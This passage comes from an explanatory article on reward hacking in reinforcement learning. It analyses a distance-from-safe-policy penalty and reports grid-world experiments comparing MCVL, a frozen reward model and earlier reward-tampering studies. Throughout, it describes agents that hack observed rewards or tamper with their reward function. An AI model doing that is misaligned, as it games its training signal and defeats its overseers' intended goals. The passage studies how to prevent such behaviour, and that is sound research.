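where $J$ is the return in observed reward, $D$ is the distance from the safe policy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They report that this mitigated reward hacking in four realistic settings, including the training of language models on human feedback.

The difficulty is that good new behavior may be as far from the safe policy as hacking is. Suppose the safe policy has an observed return of 5, the oracle's policy 8 and the hacking policy 20. If the oracle's policy is at distance 1 from the safe policy and the hacking policy is at distance 2, the oracle's policy beats the safe one only when $\lambda$ is below 3 and beats the hacking policy only when $\lambda$ is above 12, so no value of $\lambda$ does both. If the hacking policy were at distance 10, any value between about 1.3 and 3 would work.

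Opryshko and colleagues made this comparison in their four grid worlds, using the policy learned from clean data as the safe one. For each of ten seeds, they checked whether the oracle's policy ranked above both the safe policy and the hacking policy at some value of $\lambda$. They used two distance measures, the χ² measure favored by Laidlaw et al. and the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They also tried two ways of turning Q-values into a policy. One picks actions with softmax probabilities, and the other takes the action with the highest Q-value except for 5% random choices.

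| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, either distance | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of seeds for which a suitable $\lambda$ existed. In Rocks and Diamonds, no seed had one, although MCVL and the frozen reward model both solved that task.

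The calculation ranks three finished policies and doesn't train an agent with the penalty. An agent trained that way might find another policy that improves on the safe one without hacking, even if it falls short of the oracle. The result also depends on the choice of safe policy, since a suitable $\lambda$ would be more likely to exist if the safe policy were closer to the oracle's. MCVL doesn't need a safe policy to stay near, but it does need clean data, and in these experiments the safe policy came from the same data.

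### Earlier tests and later work

Opryshko and colleagues cite four earlier works on judging changes by one's current utility and state that none of them evaluates the idea in practice. That is a fair description of one of the four, the 2021 paper on reward tampering by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, which presents causal diagrams, claims and pseudocode. But Opryshko and colleagues overlook the 2019 rocks-and-diamonds experiment by Everitt and colleagues, in which a model-free current-reward agent did not tamper with its reward function. That agent also learned value functions, so it counts against the further claim that nobody had put the idea into practice for standard value-based learning, unless "standard" excludes learning from counts of rocks and diamonds.

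The newer experiments are still a large advance. The 2019 results cover one small grid, whereas Opryshko and colleagues report seven tasks with ten seeds each, describe their settings in detail and have released their code. The two projects also test different things, since the 2019 agent could read the current reward parameter, while MCVL never reads the reward function and has to infer it from clean data. The frozen reward model lies between them because it scores outcomes by a fixed function that it first had to learn.

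Opryshko and colleagues presented the work at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montreal in August 2026. No independent replication, published reply or follow-up study appears to have come out since, so the evidence for both MCVL and the frozen reward model comes from one research group.
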